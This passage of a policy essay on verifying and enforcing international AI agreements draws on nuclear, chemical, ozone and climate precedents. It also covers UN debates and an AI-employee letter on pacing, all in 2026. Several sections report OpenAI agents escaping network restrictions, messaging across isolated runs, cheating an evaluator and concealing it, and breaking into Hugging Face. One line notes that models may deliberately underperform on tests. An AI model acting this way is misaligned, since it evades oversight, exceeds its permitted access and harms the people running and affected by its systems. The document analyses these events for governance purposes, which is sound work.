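A state gains from cheating when this is above zero, which means when p < B ÷ (B + S). With B = 3 and S = 1, inspectors need a better than 75% chance of catching the project to deter it.

| Gain if undetected (B) | Penalty if caught (S) | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |

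Some officials believe that the first country to build superintelligence could permanently dominate all the others. Anyone who believes this, rightly or wrongly, puts B very high, perhaps at 99 in these units, and nobody can promise to find 99% of hidden sites. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would put B low, because it would gain nothing by building one in secret, and it would need little watching.

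The model assumes that a violator that is caught loses everything it gained, which makes inspections seem a stronger deterrent than they would be. If a government could keep half of a gain of 3 after getting caught, a penalty of 1 would not deter it even if detection were certain. North Korea, for example, kept its programme after inspectors caught it.

Suspicion also makes cheating more attractive, because a government that thinks its rival may be cheating expects to lose something by keeping the agreement. If that expected loss is 0.5, the chance of detection needed in the 75% case rises to 87.5%.

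Inspectors are more likely to catch a long secret project than a short one. An inspectorate with a 30% chance of finding a secret programme in any given year has a 76% chance of finding it within four years, and a bomb programme usually takes at least that long. A training run might take 100 days, which would give the same inspectorate only a 9% chance. Brundage warns that some important changes to an AI system might take "hours, minutes, or even seconds", although nobody knows yet whether the most dangerous ones would be that quick.

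### Raising the cost of getting caught

States weigh both the size of the penalty for a violation and the chance that anyone will impose it, so governments that hesitate to punish need much better inspectors. If the penalty is 4 and always follows detection, inspectors need to catch 43% of violations to deter cheating. If states expect the penalty only one time in four, its expected size falls to 1, and inspectors need to catch 75%.

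An automatic penalty, such as the loss of chips under Belfield's plan, would make punishment more certain. If members who cheat would lose rewards such as chips or access to AI models, that loss also counts as part of S. Rewards also give countries a reason to join, whereas heavy punishments may keep them out or drive them to leave. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

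Few outsiders could punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement. The most credible penalty for either is that the other would also stop complying and go back to racing. The rival could do this without a vote or evidence that would satisfy a third country. But it would hurt the violator much less if the violator had already built a large lead by the time its rival found out.

### Iran

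In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed a secret uranium-enrichment plant in Iran. IAEA inspectors then pieced together 18 years of undeclared nuclear work. The agency's Board found Iran in breach in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions from December 2006. According to Wasil, the sanctions led to the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran shrank its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from the sanctions.

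The deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that other countries would have time to negotiate if Iran decided to build one. It also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

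Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was respecting the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The first Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and didn't allow enough inspection, which the deal's supporters denied. Iran now faced US sanctions even though it had complied, so it had much less reason to keep complying. It began to exceed the limits in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far below the 90% typical of weapons, and had cut back the inspectors' access.

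On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains more than ten of its "significant quantities". Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions in September through the deal's special procedure, over Russian and Chinese objections. In November, the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium at the bombed sites, so it could no longer verify where the material was.

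A longer war followed in 2026. Almost seven months into it, on 22 September, Trump insisted to the General Assembly that the war was necessary because of the nuclear threat, according to PBS News' *WATCH LIVE* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that he expected a peace deal after the American midterm elections and warned that he could annihilate Iran without one.

The bombing damaged Iran's plants, but inspectors lost track of the uranium, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again within a year. An attack on a secret AI project could go wrong in a similar way if it destroyed the chips but left copies of the model in places that no inspector knew about.

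During the June 2025 attacks, Brundage wrote that hardly anyone doubted the inspectors' main findings, yet "bombs are still falling". Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks the crisis might not have happened if the nuclear deal had survived. But Brundage concludes that an agency can't tell governments what to do when a country refuses to follow the rules, or when the rules miss the problem because members could agree only on the very worst risks.

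The essay also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. Inspectors of AI could probably track the ten largest data centres, but would find it much harder to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated AI research. Brundage hopes trustworthy AI auditors could eventually help with such details, but doesn't claim anyone knows how to build them.

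### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does for chemical weapons roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear material, with stronger inspection powers on paper. If one member accuses another of cheating, the OPCW can send a "challenge inspection" with 12 hours' notice. No member had ever requested one when Wasil wrote about the organisation in 2024. Governments may fear that the inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused country would retaliate by requesting an inspection of them.

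Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The next year it handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but it had not declared everything. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and joint UN-OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate.

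The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base, but government forces carried out another chemical attack a year later. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, a very mild penalty for gassing civilians. Wasil reports that Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. Inspectors could not search freely for the missing weapons until rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

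In 2024 the United States determined that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and it imposed sanctions. The OPCW later tested samples from the Ukrainian front at Ukraine's request and found CS, a riot-control gas that the convention bans in war, but it had no mandate to determine who had used it. Russia is still a member of the OPCW. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in a November 2023 vote, before the American finding, so Wasil overstates the penalty by listing the loss of Russia's seat at the OPCW among the consequences.

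Wasil concludes that inspectors give governments valuable facts, but that enforcement depends on the great powers and gets harder as tensions rise. This dependence is a bigger problem for AI than for chemical weapons. Syria escaped punishment because a permanent member of the Security Council protected it. The United States and China are permanent members themselves, so each could veto any penalty against its own AI projects.

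### Where agreements held

The full record is less bleak than these cases suggest. About 190 countries have joined the NPT, and the IAEA's Board has found only six of them in breach of their safeguards obligations. Of those six, Romania reported a violation by its own former dictatorship, and Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors compared its production records with the material it still had and found no sign that any was missing. South Korea and Taiwan dropped weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which protected both. Losing that protection would have been a severe penalty.

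By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed, under the OPCW's supervision, all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Most of these weapons had belonged to Russia and the United States.

The low number of breaches makes the NPT look more effective than it is, because most members never wanted a bomb. The countries that wanted one most were also the least likely to join. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. The NPT recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. An AI treaty could have 180 members and still not include any country with a frontier AI developer.

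The closest precedent for a deal between the two AI leaders is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. But neither side had much to gain by cheating in the early years, since both kept long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets. Governments might expect to gain far more by breaking an agreement on superintelligence.

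Wasil doesn't expect any agreement to last forever. International agreements tend to have decades of fairly good compliance, interrupted by periods of friction. Wasil thinks this could be enough for AI if the aim is to give safety researchers more time, and suggests that a joint laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to work out how to build superintelligence safely. The missile treaty did well by that standard, even though it collapsed.

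### What governments said at the UN in September 2026

Governments talked about AI far more at the 2026 General Assembly than ever before. In the general debate, 128 of the 194 delegations raised it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. More delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The UN's scientific panel had just published a brief on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, in which it warned of a small but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

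Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI and said that people who fear AI exaggerate, as do people who warn about climate change. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) notes that the climate report he mocked never said that everyone would die. The administration does want some partners. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg of the State Department had offered "innovation sovereignty", under which free-market economies would work together instead of each trying to control its whole supply chain. Helberg's declaration asked governments to approach AI mainly as an opportunity, so it would do little to restrain a developer.

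China took the opposite position at a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Beijing gives up little by taking this position for now. It already regulates its own companies, it has a veto in the Security Council, and the American refusal means that nobody will test its offer soon.

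António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, asked for global rules and a "central role" for the UN in setting standards. He also said a few large companies must not be the ones to regulate the industry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). The foreign minister of France, which chaired the Security Council meeting, went further. He said AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged countries to write common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make AI the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

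Many other governments worried as much about access as about danger. Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). India has long made a similar complaint about the NPT. President Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI and said a common legal framework was long overdue.

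South Korea proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits of AI. Its position matters because Belfield's chip agreement would need South Korea to stop selling chips to violators. The government might find this hard to reconcile with the hub's aim, but it could also offer access to the hub as a reward for compliance.

### Support for a panel and support for inspection

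Most of these speeches are not clear evidence of support for an agency like the IAEA, because a government can want standards, a convention or a larger role for the UN without wanting foreign inspectors in its data centres.

| | UN scientific panel | Common international rules | International inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voted against its members | Rejects global governance | Would follow from global governance, which it rejects |
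| China | Voted for | In favour, within the UN | Open to "oversight", but has not defined it |
| EU | No member state voted against | In favour, with the UN in a central role | Costa asked for regulation, not inspectors |
| Russia | Voted for | Only by consensus between governments | Wants each state to decide on its own controls |

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi's position. The White House is certainly isolated in its attitude to the danger, but less so on the issue of inspections. Russia told the Security Council that people must keep control of AI, but that each country should decide on the controls for itself. Russia voted for the panel, but its position would rule out an inspectorate with powers of its own.

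Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the clearest requests for verification at the Security Council meeting. He asked for systems that would let states assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Liberia's ambassador argued that the Council must not wait for a collapse before it organises a collective defence. But the veto makes the Council a poor place to organise a defence against the leading developers.

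The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes governments working on AI through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new bodies, which are open to all countries. Under the model, a coalition would have willing members but could do little to punish the United States or China. A deal between those two would cover the countries with the most to gain from cheating, and each could punish the other by racing again. The UN's bodies have the widest membership but no penalties.

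The main positions had changed little by the end of November. Trump still opposed global regulation, and his "minimum guardrails" with Xi came without any announced way to check them. For now, p depends on what the two countries' intelligence agencies can find out.

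## Whether scientific agreement must come before binding rules

A government's hope of gaining from cheating on binding rules depends partly on whether it thinks anyone could control a superintelligence, and scientists still disagree about that. Supporters of a panel want to settle more of the facts first, because rules based on weak evidence may forbid the wrong things. Supporters of an agency or a halt fear that the danger will arrive before scientists agree.

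Some governments are no longer waiting for scientific agreement. In September 2026, twenty countries and the EU, but not the United States or China, asked the UN for a watchdog with the power to verify compliance (Linford, 2026, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who in July had defended the UN panel's refusal to make recommendations, called at the Security Council that same week for frontier AI to be licensed.

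### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere that destroyed ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Estimates of the damage kept changing for years. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of 16.5%, but in 1984 it expected only 2% to 4%.

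Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, soon after that low estimate. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that the convention committed them to research, cooperation and monitoring but contained no controls. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. An international assessment by about 150 scientists then projected an ozone loss of about 9% by the late twenty-first century if emissions continued at their 1980 rate.

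On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. The group of twenty countries that approached the UN about AI is almost as large, but Montreal's first signatories included the United States and most of the other big CFC producers.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol after thirteen years of research, but before they knew what had caused the ozone hole. Talbot explains in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that data released after the signing confirmed the link to CFCs and similar chemicals, and that the drafters had planned for this uncertainty by requiring periodic assessments. Standing expert panels now report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. After the panels' first reports, governments met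 in London in June 1990 and agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

Science was only part of the reason governments agreed to halve CFCs. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how DuPont, ICI and other chemical companies shaped governments' negotiating positions. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had a quarter of the CFC market and patented a way to make the leading substitute in 1980, and concludes that the company could back regulation only because substitutes existed. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, disagrees, arguing in comments published in *lost in ozone again* (2011) that the advances that showed substitutes were viable all came after the decision to halve CFCs.

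These accounts can be reconciled. DuPont had a promising chemical in 1980 but little reason to manufacture it on a large scale until a treaty guaranteed buyers. Patenting of substitutes rose sharply after 1987. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive.

New evidence had its clearest effect after the signing. In a March 1988 letter to the US Senate, quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still said that the science did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

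The Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). But *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) calls the CFC phase-out a "best-case scenario" for the producers and contrasts it with the delayed phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide. American strawberry growers kept getting exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline. The same treaty and the same kind of expert panels covered both chemicals, so the difference probably came from economics.

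### Climate and nuclear weapons

In its first report, published in 1990, the IPCC, founded two years earlier, expected to need a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect beyond doubt. Governments still adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and agreed in it that a lack of full certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The convention set a goal but no binding limits on emissions.

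The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 gave rich countries binding targets that averaged about 5% below their 1990 emissions. It took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and is not legally bound to meet it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2015.

Climate targets thus became less binding as the science became firmer, although more countries accepted them. Every economy used fossil fuels, and scientific agreement could not make them cheap to replace. By contrast, every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, according to E-International Relations.

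AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but it is hard to replace, like fossil fuels, because no substitute for frontier AI would give a government the same military and economic advantages.

Nuclear control began without a standing scientific panel. After Hiroshima nobody needed one to show that the bomb was dangerous, yet the Baruch Plan still failed and the NPT took effect only in 1970. Governments did ask scientists the narrower question of whether a network of monitoring stations could detect nuclear tests. Experts from both sides of the Cold War studied it in Geneva for seven weeks in the summer of 1958 and agreed that such a network could. Negotiations on a test ban began that October.

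New American data soon showed that underground tests were harder to identify than the experts had thought, and the 1963 treaty left those tests out. Even so, the experts had given the diplomats something specific to negotiate about. An AI panel could do the same by assessing what inspectors can detect. Rival governments may find it easier to agree on that than on the probability of catastrophe.

### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

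AI has been improving faster in recent years. Scores on an index of about 40 AI tests in the United Nations' preliminary report have risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a similar doubling time, about 131 days, for the period since 2023. METR's older set of tasks gave 165 days, so better measurement made progress look faster.

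The table compares the 4.6-month doubling time with the time that institutions have taken.

| Interval | Months | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face to the UN panel's brief | 2 | 0.4 |
| One yearly report to the next | 12 | 2.6 |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 30 | 6.5 |
| IPCC's founding to the climate convention | 42 | 9 |
| Climate convention to Kyoto | 67 | 15 |
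| Kyoto to Paris | 216 | 47 |

Extrapolating to 47 doublings isn't sensible, and longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous. But even in the thirty months the ozone negotiators took, task lengths could grow about ninetyfold. A treaty based on what AI could do when talks began would be badly out of date by the time governments signed it.

A yearly report can become outdated within months. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that AI agents could not yet act on their own for long enough to make loss-of-control scenarios real, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems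 before the companies stopped the attack. The report had warned that agents' abilities were growing quickly, but a minister who relied on its February finding in July would still have misjudged the risk.

### Faster assessments

More frequent reports can solve part of this problem. The safety report's two key updates in 2025 came out six weeks apart, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

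The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also shown that it can work quickly. It published its brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September 2026, about two months after the attack, and plans to update it. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It offers decision-makers options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any of them.

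Governments are now slower than the scientists. The Security Council heard from Bengio two days after the brief came out, but the UN's Global Dialogue on AI doesn't meet again until May 2027, when the brief will be eight months old. The Dialogue also can't make binding rules. Publishing more often won't help much unless someone has the authority to act on the findings.

### Commitments that take effect at a threshold

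Governments could agree in advance on what to do if AI reaches a certain level of capability, even if they disagree about when it will. For example, they could agree that if a model can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack unaided, its developer must keep it off the market until independent testers have checked its safeguards. A government that thinks this threshold is far away gives up little by signing.

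AI companies already make promises of this kind, but the UN panel notes that they choose the thresholds themselves and that nobody outside the companies has to verify them. A response published by AAP to the 2026 safety report praises such "if-then" commitments but warns that risk management still has few quantitative benchmarks.

The threshold has to be low enough to leave time to respond. If AI improves at a steady rate, then:

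trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(months needed to respond ÷ months per doubling)

Suppose governments decided that an AI able to complete 160 hours of skilled software work alone would be too dangerous to leave unsupervised. If the length of task AI could complete doubled every 4.6 months, and governments needed 12 months to put inspectors in place, their commitment would have to take effect when AI could complete about 26 hours of work. If they needed 24 months, it would have to take effect at about 4 hours, which leading systems have already passed. Slow institutions therefore need much lower thresholds, which are harder to justify to sceptics.

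*Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the US Congress to consider a delay with a similar trigger, an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. Even 90 days is only about two-thirds of a doubling period. Ninety days is long enough to produce a scientific brief like the UN panel's but far too short to negotiate a treaty, so governments would need to agree on the next step before the wait began.

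Tests are the weak point of these commitments. METR's set of tasks has relatively few that the latest models cannot complete, so it may soon be unable to show when they cross a higher threshold. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Belfield would instead use training compute, which is easier to count but measures danger less directly. An agreement could use both tests and compute, with a serious incident as a third trigger that doesn't depend on any test.

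### A framework treaty and a body that can act

Governments could also begin with a framework treaty that covers research, reporting and emergency contacts, then add stricter protocols. Huang proposes this route for China's AI organisation. Moving from a framework treaty to a protocol took two and a half years for ozone and five and a half for climate, and the first binding climate targets took effect seven years after that. A framework treaty keeps negotiators talking, but it can also let governments appear to act while they postpone the hard decisions.

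The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening rules would suit AI better than that of the climate treaties. Members can vote to speed up cuts in a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the decision binds all of them without further ratification. Only new chemicals require an amendment that each country must ratify. The climate convention's members have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus. Members of an AI treaty could lower a compute threshold by vote and require ratification only for new kinds of restriction.

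The great powers might reject a system in which others could outvote them. The Montreal Protocol's original voting rule required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power in the same way, the United States could block any change alone. That might persuade it to join, but China would be very unlikely to accept the arrangement.

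A scientific panel could feed its findings to a standards body. The ozone panels report to a meeting of governments that can tighten the rules, and their technical experts advise on which uses still need exemptions. The UN's AI panel has no such rule-making body to report to. Belfield proposes building an agency in stages out of national AI safety institutes, international summits and the state-of-the-science reports that Bengio leads. The institutes could turn the UN panel's findings into tests without waiting for a treaty.

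This arrangement would put more pressure on the scientists. A government that expects a finding to restrict its companies has a strong reason to fight over its wording, as oil exporters do at the IPCC. Dividing the work would ease this pressure: the panel would assess the evidence, independent testers would decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and governments would decide the consequences.

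### What would favour each order

Scientists do not have to agree on everything before governments can act. The UN panel's account of the OpenAI incident is already disputed. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws the immediate lesson that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that this account makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and pushes aside proven forms of legal liability.

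Either explanation would justify requiring companies to secure their test sites and report incidents. Justifying a halt to training would take much more support for the panel's graver concern. Future incidents could help decide between the two explanations. If the break-ins stop once companies improve their security, governments will have more time to study the rest. If agents keep trying to escape from well-secured systems, waiting will be harder to defend.

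There is also more reason to put assessment first if AI progress slows, or if another year of research could probably resolve a specific disagreement. Rules should come first where the harm might be irreversible or where delay would make control harder. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, and that governments can make use of this concentration for only about as long as it would take to develop and install the monitoring hardware. Work on that hardware would therefore have to begin before scientists agree on the danger, even if governments later decide they don't need it.

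## What AI company employees asked for and how it was received

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to start preparing tools to control the speed of AI development in case the world ever needed them. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for one, and President Trump had refused.

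### Anthropic's call and the Hugging Face break-in

In June, Anthropic had published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and had called for a verifiable way to pause, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained at about the same time in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments were too slow. He compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Four years earlier, he wrote, AI models could hardly program at all, and now they did most of the programming at the big AI companies.

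*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order that June letting companies choose whether the government should review their new models. When the White House suspended two Anthropic models the same month, it had to use export-control law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety.

In mid-July, Hugging Face reported that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems, and on 22 July OpenAI acknowledged its part, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Early reports described a model that had escaped from its test environment to get a better score. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

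The letter came out six days after OpenAI's admission. The break-in probably made people more willing to sign the letter but is unlikely to have prompted it. The text is about automated research, not hacking, and it had 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, so the organisers had probably started collecting them before the admission.

### The request

The signatories reason that the leading companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society might need to "buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

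They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort" to build technical and governance tools for pacing, or controlling the speed of AI development across companies and countries without necessarily stopping it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints the letter in full and thinks its organisers chose their words very well. People who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree to build the tools. "Pace" also sounds milder than "pause" or "shutdown". The tools would apply only to "automated AI development", which excludes most current uses of AI.

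The letter does not name a panel, agency or treaty. It sets no threshold or deadline, does not specify who would decide when to use the tools, and mentions no country except the United States. Supporters of Belfield's agency, the MIRI treaty or a deal between Washington and Beijing could all sign it, since each of these plans needs ways to check what rivals are doing with their chips. The letter offers less to someone who wants only a scientific panel, because a panel can't control the pace of AI development.

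In their comments, the signatories disagreed widely about the next step. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought only the United States and China were needed to begin with. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted companies to disclose more at home before governments built up the capacity for verifiable international coordination. Their colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular institution.

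Starting early makes sense because some of the tools will take years to build. Harack and colleagues estimate about five years. A government that waited to start building them until it wanted to slow down would have to do so without them.

But automated research, the activity the signatories chose, is one of the hardest to monitor because it mostly uses finished models. A register of chips would show which companies could automate their research, but not which ones were doing it.

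The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that the letter does not specify what form an intervention would take or include evidence that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz replied that including either would have been a serious mistake, which is probably right for a document that needed signatures from rival companies. But the omissions left the government with no specific proposal to accept or refuse. The Institute for Progress tried to fill that gap with its 23 recommendations.

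### Who signed

The letter stayed open for new signatures, so the total depends on the date. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on 28 July, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, when Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* gives more than 1,290, and the programmer Simon Willison had quoted 1,324 by 2 August.

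On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask searched the list for the names of three companies and compared the results with each company's staff count on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprints the figures.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

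Almost half of the signatures came from Anthropic, the smallest of the three companies. If Trask and akrolsmir used the same version of the list, only about 40 signatories came from elsewhere, including Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

These percentages don't reliably show what AI researchers think, because LinkedIn's counts include salespeople and lawyers as well as scientists, and people may have had many reasons for not signing. But 4% is far from a majority, and the group that newspapers called "AI insiders" was drawn heavily from one company.

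The signatories were unusually senior. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its head of safety Saachi Jain, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

So many bosses signed the letter that it could hardly work as staff letters usually do. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that such letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's employees did when they got Sam Altman reinstated. The signatories of this letter were trying to change the policy of a government that did not want to share decisions about AI with international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public statements by credible people give politicians cover to act.

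### Endorsements and complaints

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI progress might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic linked the letter to its own research from June. Neither company promised in its endorsement to do anything differently.

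Meta's leaders were divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reports. Days earlier, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had backed a letter that presented open-weight models as the way to make AI safe. Tools for pacing could conflict with open-weight models, since nobody can slow the use of a model that people have already downloaded.

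Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too weak. He went through it clause by clause and objected that "emerging risks" could mean either the recent hacking or the end of humanity, so readers could assume the milder danger when many signatories meant the worse one. He saw little use in "security measures" once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

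Even so, he welcomed the letter as progress and praised its clear warning about automated research. Mowshowitz prefers Soares's wording but believes that many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop", and that the organisers left the dangers vague on purpose. But that vagueness could lead a politician to conclude that the signatories wanted only better cybersecurity.

### Amodei asks for a slowdown

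The warnings became more urgent in early September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, told the BBC that people inside AI companies were frightened about what would happen to humanity in the next two years, ifeng reports. This was one person's account of how many others felt. The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist also raised concerns, saying that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

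On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI models now. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sharply accelerated progress since the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

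He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to display the failures that researchers needed to study. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He was not asking companies to stop training models, only to take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan had three parts:

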